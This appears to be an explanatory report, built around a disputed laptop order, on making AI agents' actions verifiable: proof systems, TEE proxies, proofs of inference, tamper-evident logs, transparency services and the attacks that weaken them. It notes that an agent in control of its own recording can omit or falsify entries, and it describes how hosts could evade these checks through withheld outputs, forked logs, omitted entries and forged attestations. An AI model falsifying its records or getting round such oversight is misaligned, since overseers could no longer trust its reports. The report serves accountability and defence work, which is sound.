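Grigor and colleagues designed VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) for agents of this kind. Each part of an agent can have its own type of proof, and VET specifies how a verifier combines the proofs into a checked trajectory.

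### The Agent Identity Document

VET starts from an Agent Identity Document (AID), a file that lists the agent's model and tools and how to check each one. The entry for a model behind an API contains the model's name, the server's address, the public key of whoever will witness the connection, and the hashes of two small functions. One function turns the agent's text into a web request, and the other extracts text and tool calls from the reply. Both always give the same output for the same input, so a verifier can rerun them instead of trusting the host. The hash of the whole file is the agent's ID, which changes if anyone swaps the model, a tool or a witness.

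Google's A2A protocol uses "agent cards" that describe what an agent can do. According to Otsuka and colleagues, A2A's signatures protect only the card's integrity, so they can't show that the agent behaves as the card describes. An AID makes it possible to check individual outputs, but the customer needs to get its hash before the purchase, preferably from the supplier. Otherwise, a reseller could write a new AID afterwards to match whatever it ran.

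### How the proofs add up

Grigor and colleagues require a proof for each exchange with the model or a tool. The laptop order might take four exchanges:

1. The program sends the customer's request to the model, which asks for a product search.
2. The program sends the search to the shop, which returns a list of laptops.
3. The program sends the request and the list to the model, which asks to place an order.
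4. The program sends the order to the shop, which confirms it.

The verifier checks each proof and then checks that the exchanges are consistent with each other. The search in step 2 must be the one the model requested in step 1, and the list in step 3 must be the one the shop returned. If the reseller showed the model a fake list, the trajectory would fail the second check even if every exchange was genuine.

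Under VET's soundness claim, a malicious host has only a negligible chance of getting a verifier to accept an output that does not come from a valid run of the agent in the AID. If such an output passes and the exchanges fit together, someone must have forged at least one component's proof. With *n* proofs, each forgeable with probability at most *ε*, the chance of any forgery is at most *nε*.

The claim holds only against certain attackers:

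Adv_agent = Adv_model ∩ Adv_tool 1 ∩ Adv_tool 2 ∩ …

Each Adv is the class of attackers that a proof system can withstand. The symbol ∩ means the whole agent withstands only attackers that every component withstands. If the proof of the model's reply relies on a witness and the proof of the product search relies on Intel's hardware, an attacker who corrupts the witness can forge the decision to buy, however good the hardware is.

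VET also assumes that outside services neither misbehave nor collude with the host, and it does not stop the host from withholding outputs. If the model had a 1% chance of ordering forty laptops, a host that repeated step 3 a hundred times before placing any order would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of seeing that order at least once. It could then forward that attempt and withhold the rest. The proofs also do not show when an exchange took place, so a host can replay an old one. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding cryptographic timestamps or public random values to prevent replays.

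### Web Proofs

The host's own recording of its connection to a server cannot prove what the server sent. TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, gives the client and the server the same secret keys, and the server does not sign its replies. The host, as the client, can therefore write a false reply and authenticate it with the shared keys. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) likens such a transcript to a screenshot that its owner could have edited. Proof requires a witness that takes part while the connection is open.

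Grigor and colleagues use the name Web Proof for a transcript with such a witness, the notary. They build theirs with TLSNotary, an open-source protocol from a research lab at the Ethereum Foundation. It relies on multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate something together while each keeps its own data secret. A Web Proof goes as follows:

1. The host connects to the server, and the notary joins in through multi-party computation. Each holds only a share of the session keys.
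2. They encrypt the request and process the reply together. As TLSNotary's *MPC-TLS* explains, the host can neither construct requests alone nor forge the server's responses. The notary sees only encrypted data, and the server sees an ordinary connection.
3. The notary signs commitments to the data and to the server's identity. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it.
4. The host chooses which parts to reveal. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing anything else, to establish that these parts match the commitments.
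5. The verifier checks the notary's signature and the server's identity, then uses the two functions in the AID to check the request and the reply.

The host will usually hide its API key, which works like a password for the model's service. It may also hide the system prompt and reveal it to an expert only if a dispute arises, as with an attested hash of the prompt. TLSNotary's *Introduction* says that a host can prove properties of data without revealing it, for example that a price was below $1,500.

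A notary that colludes with the host can sign a conversation that never happened. A customer who acts as the notary need not trust anyone else, but an insurer would then have to trust the customer. The TLSNotary project suggests requiring separate signatures from several independent notaries. That works well for a bank balance, which the host can request several times, but poorly for an order that the host should place only once. Running the notary in a TEE is more practical. In Grigor and colleagues' tests, a 32-message session took about 12% longer this way, and the notary still could not read the messages.

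TLSNotary is also unfinished. The project announced its first beta release on 14 November 2026. The protocol supports TLS 1.2 but not the newer TLS 1.3, so it cannot notarise a connection to a server that accepts only TLS 1.3. A roadmap from PSE, the lab that develops it, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused.

### TEE proxies

A TEE proxy is a program in trusted hardware that contacts the server on the host's behalf. It does not need multi-party computation:

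1. The host checks the proxy's attestation, which includes a public key, and encrypts the request with that key.
2. The proxy decrypts the request, opens its own connection to the server and forwards the request.
3. The proxy reads the reply, signs a record of the exchange and returns both to the host.
4. The verifier checks the signature and checks that the signing key belongs to a program with the expected measurement.

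The server doesn't have to change, but the proxy can read the whole exchange. The verifier has to trust the hardware to protect the signing key, and the host has to trust it to keep the request and reply secret. Grigor and colleagues consider secrecy the harder of the two to guarantee, because an attacker may be able to read a TEE's data without being able to alter its program.

Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, recently switched to this method to verify payments. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) reports that Peer's verification time fell from about thirty seconds to under one. TLSNotary promotes the rival method and says it is not a neutral party. It accepts that the switch made payments harder to forge, because previously one dishonest operator at Peer could have signed for a payment that never happened. But it objects that the user's login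 credential, which used to go only to the bank or payment service, now passes through the proxy in readable form. An attacker who forged AWS's attestations could collect these credentials while every signature still verified.

### Benchmarks and the VeriTrade agent

Grigor and colleagues timed both methods on Google Cloud machines, with 500-byte requests and one-kilobyte replies. The times below are averages in seconds. The last two columns give the time for one message at the start of a conversation and one at its 32nd round.

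| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The TEE proxy was faster in every case and added at most about 18% to the response time. A Web Proof added 16% to 77% to the time for the first message. Later messages took longer because each request repeats the whole conversation, and a notarised connection takes longer to prepare when it must carry more data. Model size made little difference.

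With a single long connection, set-up took 9.8 seconds and the notary ran out of capacity after six messages. The team switched to short connections and prepared the next one while the current one was in use, which cut set-up to about 1.5 seconds and allowed all 32 messages.

Grigor and colleagues report that calls using Web Proofs typically take less than three times as long as direct calls. That fits the average over a conversation. Sending 32 messages to Claude Haiku took 136 seconds, about 2.4 times as long per message as a direct call. By the 32nd message, however, four of the five models took more than three times as long as a direct call, and Ministral 3B took nearly eight times as long. These late figures somewhat overstate the overhead, because they are relative to a direct call at the start of a conversation, and direct calls also tend to slow down as conversations grow.

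The conditions also favoured Web Proofs in two ways. First, the messages were short. A purchasing agent may read long product pages, but the notaries accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction. Second, the machines had connections of about five gigabits per second and were only about five milliseconds from the notary. Bandwidth matters because the host has to upload roughly 30 megabytes of cryptographic material before a connection begins. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives times of 3.6 seconds on simulated home fibre and 14.5 seconds on cable for a one-kilobyte request and a two-kilobyte reply.

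TLSNotary now offers a faster option called proxy mode, which needs no trusted hardware. The notary forwards the encrypted traffic and afterwards checks a zero-knowledge proof that the traffic belongs to a real session. The same exchange took 1.0 second on fibre and 1.6 seconds on cable. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) warns that an attacker who controls the network between the notary and the server could redirect the connection to a fake server, and that some websites block requests from data centres, where a notary is likely to run.

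To test VET on a whole agent, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, which trades on a cryptocurrency exchange. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through a TEE proxy, because this data is public. Claude Haiku 4.5 then chooses the trade, and a Web Proof authenticates its reply. Using a TEE proxy for the model as well would have cut the average decision time from 5.8 seconds to 4.2. The team preferred the Web Proof because requests to the model contain an API key and may contain a private prompt, and an extra 1.6 seconds matters little to an agent that trades only periodically.

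VeriTrade publishes its proofs with each trade, so anyone can check that the trade came from the agent in the AID. The experiment shows that the two methods can work together at a tolerable speed, but it did not test them against a dishonest operator.

### Checking which model the server ran

A Web Proof or TEE proxy shows which server replied, so its value depends on whose server it is. The GPT-4o in the benchmark came from a company called RedPill. A proof of that call would show that RedPill's server replied, but not that OpenAI's model wrote the answer. The relays that sell one model under another's name could pass the same check.

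The company that runs the model can supply stronger evidence, for example by running the model in a TEE and publishing attestations, as some smaller providers already do. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how a reseller can pass on encrypted prompts that only the attested program can read. Miller adds that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing a service of this kind.

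A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its model's weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the given input, which the verifier can check without seeing the weights. Generating these proofs has been slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token from LLaMA-2-7B. Grigor and colleagues estimated the overhead at 100 to 10,000 times and judged the method practical only for models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

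That judgement is now out of date. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) generated proofs for GPT-2 at 174 tokens a minute and for Gemma 3 at 86, and verification took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 GPU, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* objected that nobody outside the company could rerun its benchmark. Anthropic then released FlashProve, whose code is public. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports that it generates proofs for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at 110 tokens a second on one H100.

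FlashProve is still a prototype, with an overhead of 70 to 95 times according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). If costs rose in proportion, an answer that normally costs one cent would cost up to 95 cents. Few companies would pay that for every message, but it would be a small price for evidence about an order worth up to $60,000. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the proofs as a defence against routing services that substitute another model and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user. Only the party that runs the model can produce the proofs, so a customer can't add them to a service that doesn't offer them.

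The seller's commitment to the model's weights also needs checking. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that such a proof establishes only that some set of private weights produces this output when run in the public model design, so a dishonest seller might use weights that involve hardly any real computation. If the model's weights are public, anyone can compute the commitment and compare it with the seller's. For a private model, an independent party would have to confirm that the committed weights belong to the advertised model.

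Proofs that take less computation provide somewhat less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the server commit to the intermediate values of its calculation and reveal a sample of them. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof from an earlier system, zkLLM. But the verifier has to assume that a different model would produce recognisably different intermediate values.

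Statistical tests need no cooperation from the provider. *API-TAIL* uses a copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer is. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For each answer, the test computes

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If the advertised model wrote the answer, *z* should usually be near 0 and exceed 3 only about once in 740 answers. Honest services use different settings, which can make all their answers more or less surprising. The test therefore first adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the *z* values centre on 0. It then counts the answers with *z* still above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would produce.

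An API-TAIL audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. Cai and colleagues found that an older test did no better than chance even when a substitute wrote a fifth of the answers. But API-TAIL failed completely in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. It also needs the model's weights, which rules out most leading commercial models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) stresses that the requests must resemble ordinary traffic so that a dishonest service cannot single them out.

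These tests can check the assumption that VET leaves open, that the service usually runs the model it advertises.

| Method | What it can show | Cost | Secrecy | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Proof | this server sent this reply | 1.2 to 8 times the delay of a direct call | the notary cannot read the exchange | the notary and the server |
| TEE proxy | this server sent this reply | up to 1.2 times the delay | the proxy reads everything | the hardware vendor, the proxy's code and the server |
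| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | the committed model gave this answer | 70 to 95 times, for FlashProve | the weights stay private | the cryptography and the link between the commitment and the advertised model |
| Statistical test | the service usually runs this model | cents per audit, plus computing time | auditors send only test questions | the reference copy, and that the service did not recognise the test |

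### Choosing a method for each component

The choice of proof method depends on where a component runs and whether its messages are secret. A verifier can rerun a small function that always gives the same output for the same input. Other code on the host's machine needs attestation. For an outside service, a TEE proxy is enough if the messages are public, and a Web Proof is better if they contain passwords, payment details or private prompts. If the model's provider might be cheating, the customer should ask it for an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof, and rely on statistical audits if it offers neither.

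| Part of the laptop purchase | Method | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | attestation, or rerunning its fixed functions | Did the host alter a prompt or a reply? |
| The product page | TEE proxy | Did the shop say that the laptops were nonrefundable? |
| The model's decision | Web Proof, with the API key hidden | Which server replied, and did the model ask for one laptop or forty? |
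| The order and payment | Web Proof, with the card number hidden | What did the shop receive and confirm? |

With this evidence, the customer could check whether the reseller had removed a refund warning from its log. A Web Proof naming the supplier's server would undermine the supplier's claim that its agent never handled the order, while one naming another company's server would suggest that a substitute agent was used. If the reseller is the host, though, the customer relies on it to produce these proofs, and it could refuse. The customer should therefore agree on the AID before the first purchase and make the reseller's payment for each order conditional on receiving a complete set of proofs.

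## Keeping a log that shows tampering

Each of those proofs covers a single exchange, so someone has to store them all, along with the customer's instructions, in case of a dispute. Designers build authenticated logs in layers because each layer stops only some kinds of tampering.

### Signed entries, hash chains and erased keys

The simplest protection is for the recorder, the program that writes the log, to sign every entry. A reseller without the signing key then can't change an order for forty laptops into an order for one, and an outsider can't forge an entry. But each signature covers only its own entry, so the reseller can still delete the entry with the refund warning or reorder the entries.

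A hash chain exposes both changes. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

entry_i = (content_i, Hash(entry_{i−1}))

If the reseller deletes entry 6, entry 7 still contains entry 6's hash, which no longer matches any entry in the log. But no entry follows the last one, so the reseller can delete entries from the end and leave a shorter chain that passes every check. Anyone who holds the signing key can also alter entry 6, recompute the hashes in all the later entries and sign them again.

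An intruder who breaks into the recorder's machine may get that key. The recorder can limit the damage by using a new key for each entry. It computes a keyed hash of the entry, derives the next key from the current one, and erases the current one:

K_{i+1} = Hash(K_i)

Nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives just before entry 500 and finds K_500 can forge everything from that point on, but she can't recover K_499 or alter earlier entries unnoticed. A verifier who has kept K_1 safe can derive every key and check every entry. Crosby and Wallach call this property forward integrity in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, meaning that events logged before the logger turns dishonest stay tamper-evident. The intruder could still delete every entry after 479, but she couldn't forge a new entry 480 to hide the deletion.

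Erasing keys helps only if the host was honest at the start, because a reseller who plans to cheat can keep a copy of K_1. The verifier also holds K_1 and could forge entries, so an insurer would have to trust her. Public-key versions of the scheme prevent the verifier from forging entries.

### Merkle trees

To check a chain, a verifier needs every entry. A Merkle tree lets her check one entry with a handful of hashes. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

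```
                  H(1–8)
            /                \
       H(1–4)                H(5–8)
      /      \              /      \
  H(1–2)    H(3–4)      H(5–6)    H(7–8)
   /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
  h1  h2    h3  h4      h5  h6    h7  h8
```

Suppose entry 6 is the shop's warning that the laptops "do not qualify for refunds", and the reseller deletes the word "not". This changes four of the fifteen hashes: h6, H(5–6), H(5–8) and the root.

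An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to a tree with a given root. For entry 6, it consists of three hashes: h5, H(7–8) and H(1–4). The verifier hashes the entry herself, combines the result with h5 to get H(5–6), combines that with H(7–8) to get H(5–8), and combines that with H(1–4). If the final result equals the root, entry 6 is in the log exactly as she sees it. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 2^20 entries (about a million) needs twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

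A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. If the customer saved the root when the log had four entries, she already has H(1–4) and needs only H(5–8) to check it against the root for eight entries. If the reseller has since altered entry 3, nobody can find a value that combines with her saved root to produce the new one. If she had saved the root at six entries instead, the proof would contain H(1–4), H(5–6) and H(7–8). The first two reproduce her old root, and all three together produce the new one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a design by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling for public logs of website certificates, gives an upper limit of log2(*n*) + 1 hashes for a log of *n* entries, with the logarithm rounded up, which is 21 hashes for a million entries.

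These proofs catch a dishonest logger only if people ask for them. Crosby and Wallach's design therefore includes auditors who "challenge the logger to prove its correct behavior".

### A copy of the root held by an outsider

A reseller that controls the log and its keys can alter an entry and rebuild the entire tree. The new tree is internally consistent but has a different root, so the customer, or anyone else the reseller does not control, can detect the change if they hold the old root. Depositing the root with an outsider is called anchoring.

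Anchoring can also keep an attestation usable after its certificate expires. If an outsider received a log root covering the attestation before the certificate expired, the attestation must have existed by the time the outsider received that root.

| Attack | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Altering | changing forty laptops to one | the entry's signature, or an older root if the culprit holds the key |
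| Truncating | deleting the shop's confirmation and everything after it | an outside root that covers the deleted entries |
| Forking | showing the customer one log and the supplier another | a comparison of the two roots |
| Omitting | never logging the order | nothing in the log itself |

A fork is hard to detect because each version is a valid log. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log's operator can defeat their auditing by showing different clients different views, so users have to treat the operator as a trusted third party. The customer and the supplier can detect a fork only by comparing the roots they received for the same number of entries. If the reseller signed two different ones, they have proof of misconduct.

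Omission is the hardest of the four to handle. An agent that can reach the shop directly can place an order without going through the recorder. No signature, chain or tree will show a gap, because the recorder numbers only the events it receives. The remedy is to make the recorder the only path to the tools. For example, the recorder could hold the shop's password and the payment card, and the network could block every other connection, so that an order that bypassed the recorder would fail. A verifier would need attestation of the recorder to know that the host had kept this arrangement in place. Even then, the agent might reach the shop through another tool, such as a browser with a saved password, so the shop's own sales records remain a useful check.

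### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchoring on a public blockchain. Like the action evidence packages that Sokolov tied to a security chip, each entry records authorisation as well as the action. It has eight fields:

| Field | What it would contain for the laptop order |
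|---|---|
| Intent | the order that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | the checks that ran and whether they allowed the order |
| Human approval | who approved it, what that person saw, and when |
| Execution | the exact request sent to the shop |
| Effects | the shop's reply |
| Context provenance | hashes of the pages that the agent had read |
| Code provenance | hashes of the agent's program and tools |
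| Delegation provenance | which agent passed on the task, and with what authority |

The recorder leaves out the model's private reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. It encodes each event in a fixed format, so the same event always produces the same hash. It stores the event's contents separately, encrypted if the operator wishes, and adds only a short record with their hash to the chain. Each event has its own encryption key, so a reseller could show an insurer the three entries about the laptops and keep a thousand others secret.

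Every hundred events form an epoch with its own Merkle root, M_t. The recorder links the epochs together:

R_t = Hash(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

It then publishes R_t on the blockchain with a pointer to the previous value. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch's pointer refers to a missing value.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that once an attacker controls the host, the recorder cannot guarantee that new entries are true. It can protect only the entries written before the last anchor. In the laptop dispute, a reseller that runs the recorder is in the attacker's position from the first entry, so the log can't show that the reseller's account was ever true. But once the reseller has published a root, it can no longer change that account to suit the dispute.

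The team tested four attacks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Logs without a hash chain revealed none of the attacks, and there were no false alarms.

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, which has no successor. But it uses ordinary hashes without a key, so an attacker who edited an event and recomputed everything after it would have passed the chain's check at every position. The simulated attacker evidently did not do this. The middle column also overstates how well the Merkle tree would do against a real attacker, since only the anchored root protects against someone who rebuilds both the chain and the tree.

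Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary text log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Preparing the blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch took up to about 30 milliseconds, but a working system could do this in the background. A call to a model often takes seconds, so an agent's user would not notice the added delay. Most of these events were synthetic, but a replay of five real coding sessions gave similar relative results.

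The price of anchoring depends on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the agent produces one event a second, the latest 100 seconds are always at risk. Epochs of ten events would cut that to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

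The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, the researchers looked for the safety check that had run on a harmful action. A text search of the ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so the advantage would probably be smaller for an investigator facing an unfamiliar incident.

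### Where to anchor the root

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five options. They measured only the blockchain, so the other costs are their judgement.

| Option | Whom the verifier must trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | the log's operator | nothing | none |
| Signed summary | the holder of the signing key | whose key counts | negligible |
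| Transparency log | the log's operator | which log to use | low |
| Timestamping authority | the authority | which authority to use | low |
| Public blockchain | the blockchain's continued operation | nothing, in their view | medium |

The argument for a blockchain is that two companies in a dispute may never have agreed on a neutral party. If they have agreed on one, Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. A transparency log is a public or shared log run by a third party. A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the time it received the hash.

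To use the blockchain, a verifier has to know which account on it belongs to the recorder, and the operator publishes that information separately. Otherwise, a reseller could anchor two different logs from two accounts and later disclose the more convenient one. The blockchain also holds only the roots, so if the reseller loses or withholds the entries, the verifier can tell that a log existed but not what was in it.

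Because the customer and the reseller already have a contract, they could use a cheaper arrangement in which the reseller sends the customer a signed root, with the number of entries, after every purchase. If the reseller later produced a log that conflicted with one of those roots, its signature on the root would be evidence of tampering.

### Transparency services

Companies that want a third party to keep the record can use a transparency service. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has standardised an architecture for such services, known as SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it mainly for statements about software, such as lists of components, but the service doesn't need to understand what it registers. For an agent's log, registration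 could go as follows:

1. The supplier signs a statement that contains the hash of the trajectory, which keeps the trajectory itself private.
2. The service checks the signature and applies its published rules about what it accepts.
3. The service adds the statement to a log that it may not alter, reorder or fork.
4. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.

Anyone who trusts the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service. The architecture's sample receipt is for the last entry in an eight-entry log and contains three hashes, as in the tree above.

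A receipt proves only that the supplier made the statement, which may still be false. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues also point out that an issuer can register only some of its statements, or none. They advise recipients to reject signed statements that lack a receipt from a service the recipient trusts. Statements may also be registered in a different order from the one in which they were signed, so the trajectory still needs its own hash chain.

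The architecture became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026. The receipt format followed on 30 June, according to slides from the IETF (2026). The specification for how software should communicate with a service is approved but still with the editors. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents in late November 2026, about fifteen of them with agents in the title. The working group had adopted none of the 39. A company that builds on one of these drafts now may have to change its format.

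### A common format for agents' records

An insurer who receives logs from several developers would also want them in one format. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one. Its February version, *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (2026), defines entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. An identifier can link each tool call to its result, so a reader can tell an order the agent requested from one the shop confirmed. A signature covers the finished record, which the signer can then register with a SCITT service.

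The record must name the model, but that name is only what the recorder wrote down. A relay that sells one model as another could produce a correctly signed record with the wrong name. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele warn that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. The format has a separate field for the recording tool so that a reader can judge how independent the tool was from the agent.

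They also describe how a signer might try to disown a genuine signature by claiming that its key was stolen, or by changing the machine's clock to backdate a record. A receipt from a transparency service makes both harder because it shows that the record existed by a certain time. If the reseller registered the laptop order in March and reported its key stolen in June, an insurer would have reason to doubt that the theft explained the order.

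The proposal is still an individual draft, last revised on 31 August 2026. It was written because no cross-vendor IETF standard existed for such records, according to the slides that introduced it to an IETF group.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Under Article 12, as Birkholz, Heldt and Steele quote it, these systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". These include events that help identify situations where the system may present a risk. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and financial firms may have to keep them longer.

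These duties have not begun. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act would do little for the company with forty laptops. An office purchasing agent probably doesn't count as high-risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that even for high-risk systems, Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. A provider could comply with an ordinary, editable text file, and could delete it after six months unless another rule required keeping it longer.

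Rules for card payments may matter more to a purchasing agent. According to a summary by Birkholz and colleagues, the payment card industry's security standard calls for logs that nobody can alter retroactively and that are kept for a year. The standard applies to businesses that handle card data, which might include the reseller.

### When the signature is missing

None of these methods helps a verifier if the reseller copies the list of actions into a new file without the signatures, receipts and roots, because the new file contains nothing to check. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) prefer cryptographic logs when the verifier receives the signatures, but *TrajMark*, their watermarking proposal for coding agents, is for cases where she doesn't.

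An insurer can refuse to rely on an unsigned log, and a customer can require signatures in the contract, but neither step identifies the agent that bought the laptops. The unsigned log would look the same whether the supplier's agent signed it and the reseller removed the signatures, or a cheaper agent placed the order and never signed anything.

The supplier might still have its own signed copy, perhaps with a root anchored before the dispute began. But if the reseller has renamed the tools and paraphrased the results, the hashes will differ throughout, and the supplier will have to rely on the resemblance between the two logs as evidence. A supplier that wants to disown the order has no reason to present its copy.

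## How far the hardware and its signatures can be trusted

Suppose the reseller hands over the laptop log with its attestation intact, and every signature verifies. The insurer still has to decide how much that proves, because attestation, as Sokolov puts it, "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Anyone who relies on the attestation has to believe at least five things:

- The chip vendor designed the protections properly and certifies only genuine chips.
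- Nobody has copied the key that signed the attestation.
- The chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the protections, had no flaw that the host could exploit.
- Nobody tampered with the server itself.
- The published reference value belongs to the supplier's agent.

A reseller that owns the server can open the case, choose the firmware and spend unlimited time trying to extract the key. The party under suspicion is therefore the one best able to break these assumptions.

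### Attacks through the memory slot

A server keeps most of its data in memory modules outside the processor. In 2025 and 2026, research teams defeated TEEs with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The data in the modules is encrypted, but the encryption has two weaknesses. It is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, and someone watching the memory traffic can learn to recognise it. It also lacks freshness, so the processor can't tell the latest version of the data from an old one. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes deterministic encryption as a step back from earlier SGX hardware, taken to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

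| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Protections affected | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | a memory slot and the server's software | up to $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | the team took an attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | limited access to the motherboard | under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | attackers could take SGX attestation keys |
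| TEE.fail (2025) | a memory slot and the operating system's kernel | under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | the team took an Intel attestation key |
| DDRop (2026) | one brief visit and control of the server's software | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel's TDX signed a false measurement |

The equipment for these attacks is cheap. Keysight (2025) puts the cost at $50 to $1,000 for WireTap and Battering RAM, and KU Leuven, whose researchers helped build Battering RAM, puts that attack's cost below 50 euros. Chuang and colleagues built their set-up from second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

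The attacks are also quick. *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* (SC Media) reports that WireTap extracted a key within 45 minutes. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes. Both attacks extracted Intel keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted, so a verifier who checked for up-to-date firmware would have had no warning. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but they do not report taking AMD's own attestation key.

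Intel (2025) accepted that WireTap and Battering RAM can expose SGX attestation keys, but said that its memory encryption offers only limited protection against physical attackers. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), kept physical attacks out of scope. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). However, AMD has sometimes done more than this policy requires. For example, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware from December 2025 that protects against a different physical attack as an extra precaution.

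Intel cannot repair the underlying weakness in its current processors with an update, because an update cannot change their memory encryption. Intel does recommend an optional integrity mode against methods like Battering RAM's, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that this mode would not stop the DDRop attack from forging a measurement. Intel had also declared interposers that replay old data out of scope a year before DDRop appeared.

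The vendors' position makes sense for a large cloud company that guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its own customers. It makes much less sense when the reseller keeps the server in its own office. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator.

### What a dishonest host could sign

A host with a stolen attestation key can sign false statements about an agent. The reseller could run a cheap agent on an ordinary server and sign an attestation containing the measurement of the supplier's agent, the hash of the laptop order and the verifier's nonce. The measurement would match the reference value, the hash would match the order, and the signature would trace back to Intel's root certificate. An insurer who relied on those checks would blame the supplier for the forty laptops. According to Chuang and colleagues, a stolen key can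 sign forged attestations on any processor, so the reseller wouldn't need the machine it took the key from.

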